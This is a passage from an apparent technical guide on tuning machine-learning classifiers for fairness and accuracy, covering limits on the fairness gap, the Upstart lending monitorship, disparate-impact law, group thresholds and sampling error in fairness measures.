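A limit can only select from the available candidates, so the result depends on how good they are. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used nine language models to encode the biographies. With one of them, removing the explicit signs of gender from the text cut the divergence on the test set from 0.178 to 0.023, while the error stayed at 0.058. No choice of tolerance would have achieved that with the original text.

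They also trained on scores deliberately biased by gender, as real hiring records might be, and warn that a model with low error on these scores stays close to their bias. An accuracy floor has the same weakness whenever the labels are biased, because it limits how far the model's predictions can differ from them.

### Searching with a ceiling

A developer can apply a limit to finished models or build it into the search. Perrone and colleagues built it into a search that uses Bayesian optimisation, which decides which setting to try next from the results so far. The method fits a statistical model that predicts how well each untried setting will perform and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. From these predictions it calculates each setting's expected improvement, the average amount by which the setting would beat the best result so far, counting any failure to do so as zero.

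Perrone and colleagues fit a second model to predict the gap, and multiply:

score(x) = expected improvement(x) × P(gap(x) ≤ ceiling)

Suppose the college has a ceiling of 0.10. One untried setting has an expected improvement of 0.08 but only a 5% chance of meeting the ceiling, so its score is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004. Another has an expected improvement of 0.02 and a 60% chance, so its score is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, and the search tries it first. Improvement is measured against the best setting so far that meets the ceiling. Until the search finds one, it ignores accuracy and tries the setting most likely to meet the ceiling. If there are several ceilings and the search treats them as independent, it can multiply the probabilities of meeting each one.

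On the Adult income data with a ceiling of 0.05, this search found its best random forest five times faster than random search did. In one example run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation never found a model that met the ceiling. Random search found one, but that model was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everybody, which was correct about 76.3% of the time.

Perrone and colleagues also tuned linear models under a limit of 0.10 and compared them with three specialised training methods. The tuned models had a lower validation error than two of these methods on all three datasets. One of the two, adversarial debiasing, had an error of 0.237 on Adult, the same as predicting a low income for everybody. The third method, which builds the limit into training, did slightly better than the tuned models, with an error of 0.164 against 0.175 on Adult.

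Cruz and colleagues object that a constrained search aims at a single trade-off, which may not be achievable, and leaves developers unaware of the alternatives and how much accuracy or fairness each would sacrifice. Perrone and colleagues' results partly support this. With the same number of trials, two methods that search for a whole frontier found a better frontier overall than the constrained search did, but less accurate models under the 0.05 ceiling. The constrained search is therefore the better choice when the ceiling is fixed. If the ceiling is negotiable, the organisation needs to know how much accuracy it would gain by raising it to 0.08, for example, and a search concentrated below 0.05 provides little information about that.

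### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

A limit can come from a budget. If the college can afford $40,000 of extra mistakes at $1,000 each, its floor is 0.80. The limit can also come from the performance of the model being replaced, but then people have to agree how much worse the new model may be. Upstart, an American lending platform, and its independent monitor spent years on that question without settling it.

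Upstart's model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, partly from information about their education. In 2020, two advocacy groups raised concerns that using this information could disadvantage communities of color, and they and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 0.90 times that of white applicants. After finding this disparity, the firm looked for fairer models by removing combinations of input variables and retuning the hyperparameters.

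To set a limit on error, the monitor used Upstart's own error measure, whose details are confidential. It trained the model five times, each time testing it on a different fifth of the data. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so there was about a 68% chance that a repeat would give an average within 10 points of the first. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so it should also accept a fairer model whose average error was up to 10 points higher. The table compares two candidates with the existing model.

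| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error measure (limit 10) | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Increase in loans that applicants accept | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Decrease in lenders' and investors' expected profit | 3.6% | 12.2% |

Model 2 met the limit. Model 4 would have raised every group's approval ratio to at least 0.90, but it missed the limit. The profit figures were calculated as if the existing model's predictions were exactly right, although the monitor knew they were not.

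Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so neither candidate went into use. By the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but still refused this one. It argued that its business depends on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible. It preferred to measure the difference between two models directly by testing both on the same data.

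Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. Some test sets are harder for both models, and comparing the models on the same sets removes that shared variation. A model could be five points worse on every test set and still meet the monitor's limit. That limit also depends on how much testing the developer does. With 15 test results instead of five, it shrinks to about five points, even though the business can bear just as large a loss as before.

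But a real difference can still be too small to matter. In one of the monitor's experiments, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period and only 0.4 points worse on later ones. This is weak evidence, because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the fairer model's variables. Still, the monitor convincingly makes the more general warning that a company that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, because developers have already optimised the existing one for the chosen measure.

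The monitor also notes that some lenders keep using an ageing model until a standard measure of its accuracy has dropped by 5%, and allow a fairer model the same drop. This seems a better basis for a limit than either side's statistics, since the lender already tolerates a loss of that size.

### What the law requires

The monitor based its argument on disparate impact, a legal doctrine that works much like an accuracy floor. If a lending model disproportionately harms a protected group, the lender must show that the model serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the model may be illegal if a less discriminatory one would reasonably serve the same need. In 2022, the monitor found that no court or agency had quantified how much performance a lender must give up.

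The 80% rule doesn't provide that number either. Perrone and colleagues cite it as an example of a legal limit on unfairness, but the monitor used its own stricter ratio of 0.90 only to decide when to look for alternatives. A ratio below 0.90 did not by itself mean that the lender had broken the law.

Federal regulators have since turned against the doctrine. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, effective from 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule. It removed a test that had been in the regulations since 1977, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact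 claims, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The courts could still reverse the CFPB's rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over it on 29 October.

Some states still enforce the disparate-impact doctrine. Massachusetts settled with a student lender that it had accused of failing to test its AI models for disparate impact (National Law Review, *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*). New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are trying to overturn (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). An American lender that cites a legal duty as the reason for its limit therefore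 needs to name the state and the date.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires bias mitigation, transparency and human oversight, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys note. Such duties oblige an employer to deal with bias, but don't specify a maximum gap for the developer to use.

### When a limit gives a bad answer

Suppose the college has an accuracy floor of 0.80 and tries a fourth setting with an accuracy of 0.795 and a gap of 0.12. It makes two more wrong decisions per 400 than the medium setting and narrows the gap by another 14 points, but the floor rules it out. The college can avoid rejecting such a setting by agreeing on a margin in advance. For example, it could allow accuracy down to 0.78 as long as each extra wrong decision narrows the gap by at least one point. Some lenders make a similar exception to their 5% limit when a model would bring an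 unusually large benefit to the affected group.

Sometimes no setting meets the limits. Jung and colleagues found that training methods with built-in fairness constraints failed to find a qualifying solution on complex image and text tasks. The college should first check whether its limits are possible at all. No classifier can meet an accuracy floor of 0.90 with a gap ceiling of 0.10, because the difference in base rates limits accuracy to 0.85 at that gap. A floor of 0.80 with a ceiling of 0.20 is possible in principle, but none of the three settings meets both limits, so a wider search or group-specific thresholds might help. The college should also decide beforehand which limit it would relax if the search fails, or whether it would rather use no classifier.

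A limit on unfairness alone hides this problem, because the model that rejects everyone always meets that limit. The college therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy above that model's 0.65.

A relative floor may not be enough when one class is rare. In the kidney study, a model that flagged nobody would be about 96% accurate. The 95% rule can never set a floor above 0.95, so this model always meets it, and because the model has no fairness gap, no other model can rank above it. The same is true whenever the rarer class makes up 5% of cases or less. Jung and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging accuracy over every combination of group and class. A model that gives everyone the same label then scores 0.5, which is too low to qualify if the best model scores 0.80 and the floor is therefore 0.76.

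Developers may be tempted to move the limit after seeing the results. This is a mistake because every setting on the frontier is the best choice under some limit, so a developer who can move the limit can justify any of them. Before the search, the college should write down the limit, the reason for it, the exact measures and data, and who may change it. A setting that meets the limit on validation data may still miss it on new data, but that is no reason to change the limit afterwards.

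Changing the limit is sometimes justified, because people often set limits without knowing what is achievable. The college should then keep the original limit on record and have someone other than the developer approve the new one. The reason for the change should hold whichever setting benefits. For example, the college could lower the floor because it has hired tutors for struggling students, which makes admitting someone who might fail less harmful, but not because it prefers the strong setting's results.

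## Mapping the available trade-offs before choosing

People can better decide how large a fairness gap to allow, or how much accuracy to give up to reduce it, if they first see what is achievable. A developer can show them by producing many models, measuring the accuracy and gap of each, and discarding any model that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The models may come from a sweep over settings, a search for the whole trade-off frontier, or a single network with an adjustable trade-off. A developer can also take one accurate model and vary its decision thresholds by group, which takes almost no extra computation, so any tuned setting should have to outperform this baseline.

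### Sweeps and dominated models

In a sweep, the developer trains a model at every point of a grid or at randomly drawn settings. To remove the dominated models, the developer sorts all the models from most to least accurate, putting the fairer one first where two tie, and keeps each model only if its F is higher than that of every model before it. For the college's models P to T, this removes only S.

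A grid requires many runs when several hyperparameters vary at once. Seven mixup strengths, four learning rates and three network depths make 84 combinations, even before repeating any with new seeds. Random sampling covers the same ranges with as many runs as the available computing time allows. Cruz and Hardt drew 50 random settings for each training method they studied. Half of their runs finished within about ten minutes on one processor, but a few slow methods raised the average to almost two hours. The whole study took 20,526 processor hours.

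The developer should pool the models from all methods before removing the dominated ones, because a method can look good on its own and contribute little to the joint frontier. In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers for six stated preferences between accuracy and equalized odds, one model per preference, and compared their method with training on a weighted sum of the two losses. On the task of identifying someone's occupation from a biography, with gender as the group, their six models ranged from 88.0% accuracy with a gap of 7.9 to 75.8% accuracy with a gap of 4.3. But the weighted-sum model at the most fairness-heavy setting dominated four of those six, with 90.6% accuracy and a gap of 7.4.

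Their method was more useful for detecting toxic comments, with race as the group. When the preference changed from the second most fairness-heavy to the most, the weighted sum's accuracy fell from 74.1% to a nearly random 50.8%, and its gap fell from 5.1 to 0.1. Their method produced four models between these extremes, including one with 72.1% accuracy and a gap of 3.5.

### Evolutionary search

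A random sweep makes no use of the results it already has. Evolutionary search does, by recombining the best settings so far. d'Aloisio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, used a standard algorithm of this kind, NSGA-II, to tune random forests. Each candidate is a list of six values. Five are hyperparameters, such as the number of trees and their maximum depth. The other is the share of training records in which the algorithm flips the sensitive attribute, so that a man's record lists him as a woman. There are 13,230 possible lists, and the search explores them as follows:

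1. Train a forest for each of 50 random lists and measure its accuracy and ΔDP.
2. Rank the lists, with those that no other list dominates at the top, and keep the best.
3. Make new lists by swapping parts between pairs of survivors and occasionally replacing a value at random.
4. Train and measure the new forests, repeat for 25 generations, and return every list that no other dominates.

A run took about ten minutes on a machine with 32 processors and trained only about six new forests per generation. d'Aloisio and Moussa did 20 runs for each of eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. In all eight, the resulting forests were on average more accurate and had a smaller ΔDP than those from random search. On Adult, with race as the attribute, they had an accuracy of 0.855 and a ΔDP of 0.073, compared with 0.844 and 0.090 for random search and 0.841 and 0.102 for a random forest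 tuned in the ordinary way.

These figures average over a whole frontier, so they don't describe any one model that an organisation could use. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the search measured its candidates on the validation set or the test set. If it used the test set, the results are too optimistic.

The flipped records also complicate the comparison. If the attribute is flipped in every training record but not in the records classified later, the forest treats each group as it would otherwise have treated the other. This resembles adjusting decisions separately for each group, and the finished forest needs each person's group as an input.

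Results against existing methods were mixed. When a performance measure was paired with the average odds gap (the average difference in true and false positive rates), random forests with equalized odds post-processing supplied the most frontier models. The comparison put post-processing at a disadvantage because it aimed for the smallest possible gap, whereas the evolutionary search could contribute models all along the frontier.

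### Models with an adjustable trade-off

Both approaches train a separate model for every point on the map. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, instead train one network with two complete sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, here meaning the network's internal parameters. A number u between 0 and 1 blends them:

W(u) = (1 − u)W₁ + uW₂

For each batch of training examples, the algorithm draws u at random, makes predictions with the blended weights, and updates both sets to reduce the classification loss plus u times the gap in average scores. W₁ is therefore trained for accuracy, and W₂ for both accuracy and a small gap. An extra term in the loss keeps the two sets from becoming alike. After training, the developer picks a value of u and gets a model without retraining.

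The network takes up twice the memory of an ordinary one, and training took 36% longer on average. On a census task of predicting employment, it took 4.25 seconds against 3.53 for a single ordinary network. A hundred separate networks would take about 353 seconds. (The abstract gives 3.53 and 425 seconds, apparently because the two training times changed places.)

Han and colleagues compared this network with 20 networks trained separately at penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. On most of the census datasets and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the two frontiers nearly coincided. The method doesn't need group membership when it makes a decision, which is its main advantage over group thresholds. But a value of u doesn't guarantee a particular gap, so the developer still has to measure accuracy and ΔDP on validation data at each value.

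Some adjustable models do this less well. Taufiq and colleagues adapted an approach in which the network takes the desired trade-off as an extra input. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tested it in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* on two image and two tabular datasets. On all four, its frontiers covered the least ground of the five methods compared. They point out that such a network typically needs to be about twice as wide to match separately trained networks.

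### Why group thresholds are the baseline

Post-processing changes only the thresholds that turn a trained model's scores into decisions. Suppose the college admits an applicant from group 2 who has a 30% chance of passing and rejects another from the same group who has a 50% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves both groups' admission rates unchanged and raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4. The college can keep swapping until everyone it admits from a group has at least as good a chance as everyone it rejects from that group, which means it is applying a threshold to each group.

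Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended this reasoning to a wide range of goals and fairness measures. They proved that if decisions may depend on group membership, every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to each group's true probabilities of a positive label. This holds whether the developer reaches the rule by changing the data, the training or the decisions. For demographic parity, the rule accepts the people above the threshold, as in Zeng and colleagues' formula. But for some measures that count the benefit or harm of a decision to the person concerned, the best rule can accept the people below it, who are less likely to have a positive label.

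The theorem also gives a way to draw the frontier. The developer tries every pair of thresholds on a fine grid and removes the dominated rules. In an artificial example with two groups, Wilms and Heitz tried 1,000 thresholds per group in both directions, which makes four million rules. Evaluating them requires only counting, with no training.

Real models only estimate the true probabilities, so training and hyperparameters still matter, because better estimates raise the whole curve. The theorem covers only fairness measures based on one average per group, such as the admission rate. Equalized odds compares two rates at once, so the best rule may have to randomise some decisions.

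### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt tested whether group thresholds are as good in practice, using equalized odds as the fairness measure. They thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing because researchers usually required it to leave no gap in error rates between groups while allowing their own methods some gap, and because the methods compared often started from models of different quality.

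To remove both problems, they trained four ordinary kinds of model and 16 combinations of a model with a fairness method. With 50 random settings for each of the 20, this made 1,000 models per dataset. They used five census tasks, each once with four racial groups and once with two, and a medical dataset, for a total of 11,000 models. For each dataset, the procedure was:

1. Train the 1,000 models on the training data.
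2. For each model, use the validation data to find the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap. They call this step unprocessing, because it undoes whatever the fairness method did to the decisions.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after this step, ignoring fairness.
4. Find that model's best thresholds again under a series of limits on the gap, from zero upward in steps of 0.01.
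5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

Step 4 is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the limits are linear. The unknowns are each group's false positive rate and true positive rate. For a permitted gap r, the program is

minimise Σ [n₀(g) × FPR(g) + n₁(g) × (1 − TPR(g))], summed over groups g

subject to |FPR(g) − FPR(h)| ≤ r and |TPR(g) − TPR(h)| ≤ r for every pair of groups g and h

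Here n₀(g) is the share of all cases that are in group g and have a negative label, and n₁(g) is the share that are in group g and have a positive label. The sum is the overall error rate. For the college's Model Q, it is 0.125, which matches the accuracy of 0.875.

Each group's two rates must also be achievable with the model's scores. Every threshold gives one pair of rates, and choosing at random between two thresholds can give any pair on the line between their pairs, so the achievable pairs form a polygon. A standard solver finds the best point in each polygon, usually within seconds. At r = 0, the solution may need to randomise between thresholds, but allowing a small gap can remove that need. In one of the study's examples, a gap of 0.05 was enough.

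On every dataset, the selected model's curve matched or beat those of all the other models at every level of the gap, within 95% confidence intervals. On the income task, the researchers compared the most accurate model with the one that had the highest average of accuracy and fairness. As trained, the first was more accurate and the second was fairer. But after both were given new thresholds, the more accurate model's curve was at least as good throughout, so choosing by the average had meant choosing the model with worse scores.

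Fairness methods can still be useful in training. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. The method had produced better scores, possibly in part because it used more computing time. Training with one of these methods took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model it started from.

### Comparing mixup strengths with thresholds

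The college can make the same comparison with its three mixup settings. The weak setting has an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.40. To match the medium setting's gap of 0.26, the college has to change 28 of the weak setting's decisions in one group of 200, which lowers accuracy by at most 28/400 = 0.07, to no lower than 0.83. To match the strong setting's gap of 0.10, it has to change 60 decisions, which lowers accuracy by at most 0.15, to no lower than 0.75.

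| Gap | Accuracy of the setting with this gap | Weak setting after adjustment, at least | Any classifier, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.80 (medium) | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 (strong) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.65 (reject everyone) | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The adjusted models have (A, F) scores of at least (0.83, 0.74) and (0.75, 0.90), so they dominate medium and strong. The last column comes from Zhao and Gordon's bound.

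The worst case is also unlikely. Moving the threshold changes the borderline decisions first, and many of those were already wrong. Admitting someone with probability p of passing, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. If the 28 applicants had a 30% chance on average, the college would expect to lose 28 × 0.4 = 11.2 correct decisions, and accuracy would be 0.872, well above the medium setting's 0.80.

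A narrower gap at a higher mixup strength is not evidence that mixup made the model fairer than adjusting the thresholds could. Mixup changes the scores, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 produces different decisions. To find out whether the scores improved, the college should save every model's validation scores as well as its decisions, and trace a threshold curve for each value of a, including the run without mixup, which requires no extra training.

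If the curve for a = 3 lies above the one for no mixup, mixup has produced better scores, and the college should use both mixup and thresholds. If the curves coincide, the choice of a hardly matters. If the curve for a = 30 is lower everywhere, the strong setting's small gap came with worse scores, and the college can get the same gap while losing less accuracy.

The subgroup mixup experiments described earlier did not include this comparison. They showed improvements over training on the original data with its usual decisions, which is an easier test.

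### Setting the thresholds

Post-processing can fail if the developer is careless. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports on a thresholding tool from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness library. The tool narrowed the gap in only nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a ΔDP above 0.2. It widened the gap in three of the four that started below 0.05.

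Four of the five failures came from tiny groups. One test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could determine the largest gap between groups. When groups of fewer than 30 people were left out, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. But a measure that excludes small groups doesn't show whether the model treats them fairly.

The remaining failure was with a random forest that predicted students' results. It fitted its training data perfectly, so thresholds chosen on the same data worked badly for new students, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. Choosing thresholds on held-out data reduced the gap to 0.007.

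The tool also maximised balanced accuracy, while the original models used default thresholds. With one loan model, the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, twice the true rate. This made the bands equal, but the decisions were very different and mostly worse. The new objective, not the fairness limit, caused some of that change and some of the accuracy loss in other models. The college should therefore choose thresholds on validation data, maximising the accuracy measure it uses to compare settings.

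### Where thresholds may not be enough

Cruz and Hardt's evidence comes from tables of personal data and concerns equalized odds. On such data, common methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably produce scores close to the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues had already shown in theory that post-processing is close to optimal when scores are this close. Results were much noisier on the medical dataset than on the census tasks, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that scores may be further from the true probabilities when there is less data.

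A test on images gives weaker support. Sakata and Fukuchi compared group thresholds with two methods that build fairness into training, using demographic parity as the fairness measure. They measured the area of good trade-offs that each frontier covered. Thresholds beat both methods on Adult, one on CelebA, and neither on UTKFace (another set of faces) or COMPAS (the reoffending data), though the differences on COMPAS were about as large as the variation between runs. On a second measure, which penalises poor models along the curve, thresholds beat both methods on all four datasets. The training methods could find better individual models, but at some settings they also produced much worse ones.

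These results matter for the college, which also uses demographic parity. They show that setting thresholds on an ordinary model's scores is not always the best option. They don't overturn the earlier finding, because the comparison used a different fairness measure and did not first unprocess the competing models.

The same researchers found a way to improve on group thresholds. When the college relaxes its limit on the gap, decisions change only for people whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. The researchers' method trains the network to move scores in this range towards the threshold that gives equal rates, so that even a small relaxation recovers a lot of accuracy. The college would still set group thresholds afterwards. The combination did better than thresholds alone on all four datasets, though on Adult the improvement was small compared with the variation between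 runs.

For text, we can't tell from Du and colleagues' results whether the extra training was necessary, because they did not include group thresholds in their comparisons.

There are also cases where post-processing must fail. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge counterexamples that Woodworth and colleagues published in 2017. In a simple example, 90% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size would pass a course, and a test predicts this correctly for 80% of people, whatever their group or result. A model trained only for accuracy could ignore the test, admit everyone in the first group and reject everyone in the second, and be right 90% of the time. If it gives everyone in a group the same score, no threshold can separate strong applicants from weak ones within that group. Post-processing can then equalise the error rates only by admitting people from both groups at the same random rate,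 which lowers accuracy to 50%. A model that used the test alone would have equal error rates and 80% accuracy.

The damage comes from the information missing from the scores, not from thresholds as such. If the model had output probabilities based on both the test and the group, thresholds could have recovered the 80% rule. This is a reason to keep models that output well-calibrated probabilities and to be suspicious of one whose scores hardly vary within a group.

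In practice, the college may not know each applicant's group, or may not be allowed to use it. Openly setting a different pass mark for each race or sex is also much easier to challenge as unequal treatment than changing the mixup strength, even if both lead to the same decisions. Even if the group is left out of the data, a model can partly infer it from other features. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a trained model with no access to the group still applied a different threshold to each one.

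If the college can't use group membership, it can't choose the adjusted weak setting, so that setting no longer dominates medium and strong. The college should then compare medium and strong with other models that don't use the group, such as the weak setting with a higher threshold for everyone, or a network with blended weights. It can still draw the group-threshold curve from validation data that records the group. The distance between that curve and the best permitted model is an estimate of the accuracy lost because of the restriction.

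## Allowing for sampling error in the choice

The college measured the accuracies and gaps on only 400 applicants. Another 400 applicants, or retraining with another random seed, would give slightly different figures and perhaps a different best setting.

### The standard error of a gap

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. Suppose a classifier admits a share r₁ of the n₁ applicants in group 1 and a share r₂ of the n₂ applicants in group 2. Each rate has a variance of r(1 − r)/n. The groups contain different people, so the variances add:

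SE(ΔDP) = √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

Suppose the strong setting admits 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, which gives its gap of 0.10. The 95% interval below is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals computed this way contain the true gap in about 95% of repeated samples. A negative gap means group 2 has the higher admission rate.

| Validation set | Standard error | 95% interval |
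|---|---|---|
| 250 from each group | 0.042 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 200 from each group | 0.047 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| 450 from group 1, 50 from group 2 | 0.069 | −0.03 to 0.23 |

The first and last sets both contain 500 people, but in the last one the small group contributes almost 90% of the variance. The totals for the medium and strong settings, 1.54 and 1.60, differ by 0.06. This difference is about 1.4 times the standard error of a single gap when each group has 250 people, and less than the standard error when one group has 50.

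Estimates of equalized odds are noisier because each rate covers only part of a group. Model Q's true positive rates differ by 0.10, but only 30 people in group 2 would pass, so the standard error is 0.078. The college can't rule out that the true difference is zero.

A limit on the fairness gap also needs a margin for sampling error. With 200 people per group, the college could be 95% confident that the true gap is below 0.10 only if the measured gap were about 0.02 or less. Halving the standard error requires four times as many people.

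### Comparing two settings on the same applicants

Like Upstart, the college can compare two models more precisely by testing both on the same people. Only applicants who get different decisions from the two models affect the result. As before, each changed decision moves accuracy by 1/400 and the gap by 1/200. Suppose the medium and strong settings lead to different decisions for 60 applicants.

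| Effect of switching from medium to strong | Applicants | Change in A + F for each |
|---|---|---|
| Decision becomes right and narrows the gap | 8 | +3/400 |
| Decision becomes wrong and narrows the gap | 38 | +1/400 |
| Decision becomes right and widens the gap | 2 | −1/400 |
| Decision becomes wrong and widens the gap | 12 | −3/400 |

The changes add up to 24/400, or 0.06. The standard error is approximately the square root of the summed squares:

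√(8 × 9 + 38 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 12 × 9) / 400 = 0.037

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.13. Strong probably has the higher total, but the college can't be sure. Testing the settings on separate applicants would roughly double the standard error, to about 0.07.

### Small gaps look larger, and winners look better

An absolute gap can't be negative, so if the true gap is zero, any sampling error makes the measured gap too large. With normally distributed errors, the measured gap then averages about 0.80 standard errors. If the true admission rate is 35% in both groups, the average measured gap is 0.034 with 250 people per group and 0.057 with groups of 50 and 450. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, and is negligible for a true gap of 0.10 with 250 people per group. The bias puts a fair and useful classifier at a disadvantage against the model that rejects everyone, whose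 measured gap is zero in every sample.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six common summaries of differences between groups. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries came out too high, and the bias grew with the number of groups.

The usual bootstrap, which recalculates a score on many samples drawn with replacement from the data, doesn't fix this. When 100 groups had identical true performance, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 trials, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues subtracted both sources of noise, and their intervals then contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of trials. On the Adult dataset, the ordinary intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates between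 racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

With two groups, keeping the sign of the gap avoids much of the bias. If the gap is +0.04 on one data split and −0.04 on another, the absolute gaps average 0.04, but the signed gaps average zero. Such reversals occurred in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), where the gender gap in true positive rates for surgeons was negative in most small samples but positive in some. With the smallest samples, the test set had only 41 predicted surgeons.

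A second bias comes from choosing the best of several noisy results. Suppose every setting has a true total of 1.54 and the measured totals have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.05, which is about right for the college. The table shows how far the highest measured total exceeds 1.54 on average. The last column is for the case where the college tests all settings on the same applicants and the difference between any two measured totals has a standard error of 0.037, as above.

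| Settings tried | Excess with independent errors | Excess with shared applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

If seven mixup strengths were all equally good, the one that scored best in a search would look about 0.04 better than it is. This excess is the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per setting, which is 1.35 for seven settings. With shared applicants, the relevant standard error is 0.037/√2.

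Every model on a frontier is selected in this way, on its measured scores. Suppose 20 settings have the same accuracy and a true gap of 0.05, and their measured gaps have independent errors with a standard error of 0.047. One setting's measured gap averages 0.057, which is slightly too high, but the smallest of the 20 averages only about 0.005. The same selection happens at every level of accuracy, and models also reach the frontier through lucky accuracy scores, so a frontier built from many candidates is too optimistic along its whole length.

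### Overfitting to the validation data

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this kind of selection harms performance on new data. They define overtuning as a search ending with a setting that performs worse on new data than one the search had earlier ranked best. They reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final setting was worse than the first one tried.

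They then studied 14,400 random searches in more detail, each of which tried 500 settings on one of ten binary classification tasks. For a regularised linear model tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single validation split, they estimate that the selected setting's error was 3.0 percentage points higher on new data than on validation data. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which uses each fifth of the data for validation in turn, reduced this difference by 2.8 points. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced it by 2.6 points. The difference was larger for more flexible models.

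These searches did not measure fairness. Overfitting is probably worse for fairness gaps than for accuracy, because the standard error of a gap on the college's 400 applicants is more than twice as large.

Drawing a new validation split for each setting is another possible remedy, but the evidence is mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that it helped when a search used a single split and optimised AUC, but slightly increased overtuning across all the searches. For a grid of seven mixup strengths, shared splits are better because they allow paired comparisons.

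### Variation between training runs

A larger validation set doesn't remove the variation caused by random seeds. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted the same speech recognition model six times, changing only the seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across seeds, while the bootstrap interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. On held-out data resembling the training data, overall error varied by 0.04 points, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the variation for Black speakers.

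In a separate test of differences between accents, increasing the evaluation set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower but barely changed the spread across seeds.

Ginjala and colleagues also compared the effects of the seed and audio compression, a design choice. In a balanced experiment with three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85% of the variation in their main ethnicity gap and compression explained 8%. For gender and age, compression explained about 90%. With roughly twice as much training data, the seed usually mattered less than compression.

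Some classifiers are much more stable. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that differences between seeds were small compared with differences between methods on every dataset but one. The exception had a test set of 400 rows, the same size as the college's validation set. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a fairness correction that gave identical results for gender and residency across 20 seeds. The false positive rate for the smallest age group, 778 people, varied by only 0.005. Developers therefore have to measure the variation for their own model and data.

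Seeds and other settings can also affect which method appears best. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, compared seven methods for reducing bias while varying the seed, batch size, learning rate and network. One method had performed best in an earlier benchmark that used one group of settings, but others matched or beat it under different settings. After tuning, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset.

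### A procedure for choosing

The college can allow for these errors as follows:

1. Set aside the test data before tuning starts.
2. Divide the remaining data into training and validation sets several times. Train every setting on each split with several seeds, using the same splits and seeds for all settings.
3. Average each setting's accuracy and signed gap over the runs.
4. Draw applicants with replacement within each group, keeping all the predictions for each person together. Recalculate both scores for every setting from the same draw, and repeat this at least 1,000 times.
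5. Treat settings as tied if the intervals for the differences between them include zero, and choose between them by a rule set in advance.
6. Measure the chosen model once on the test data, and report the result even if it is disappointing.

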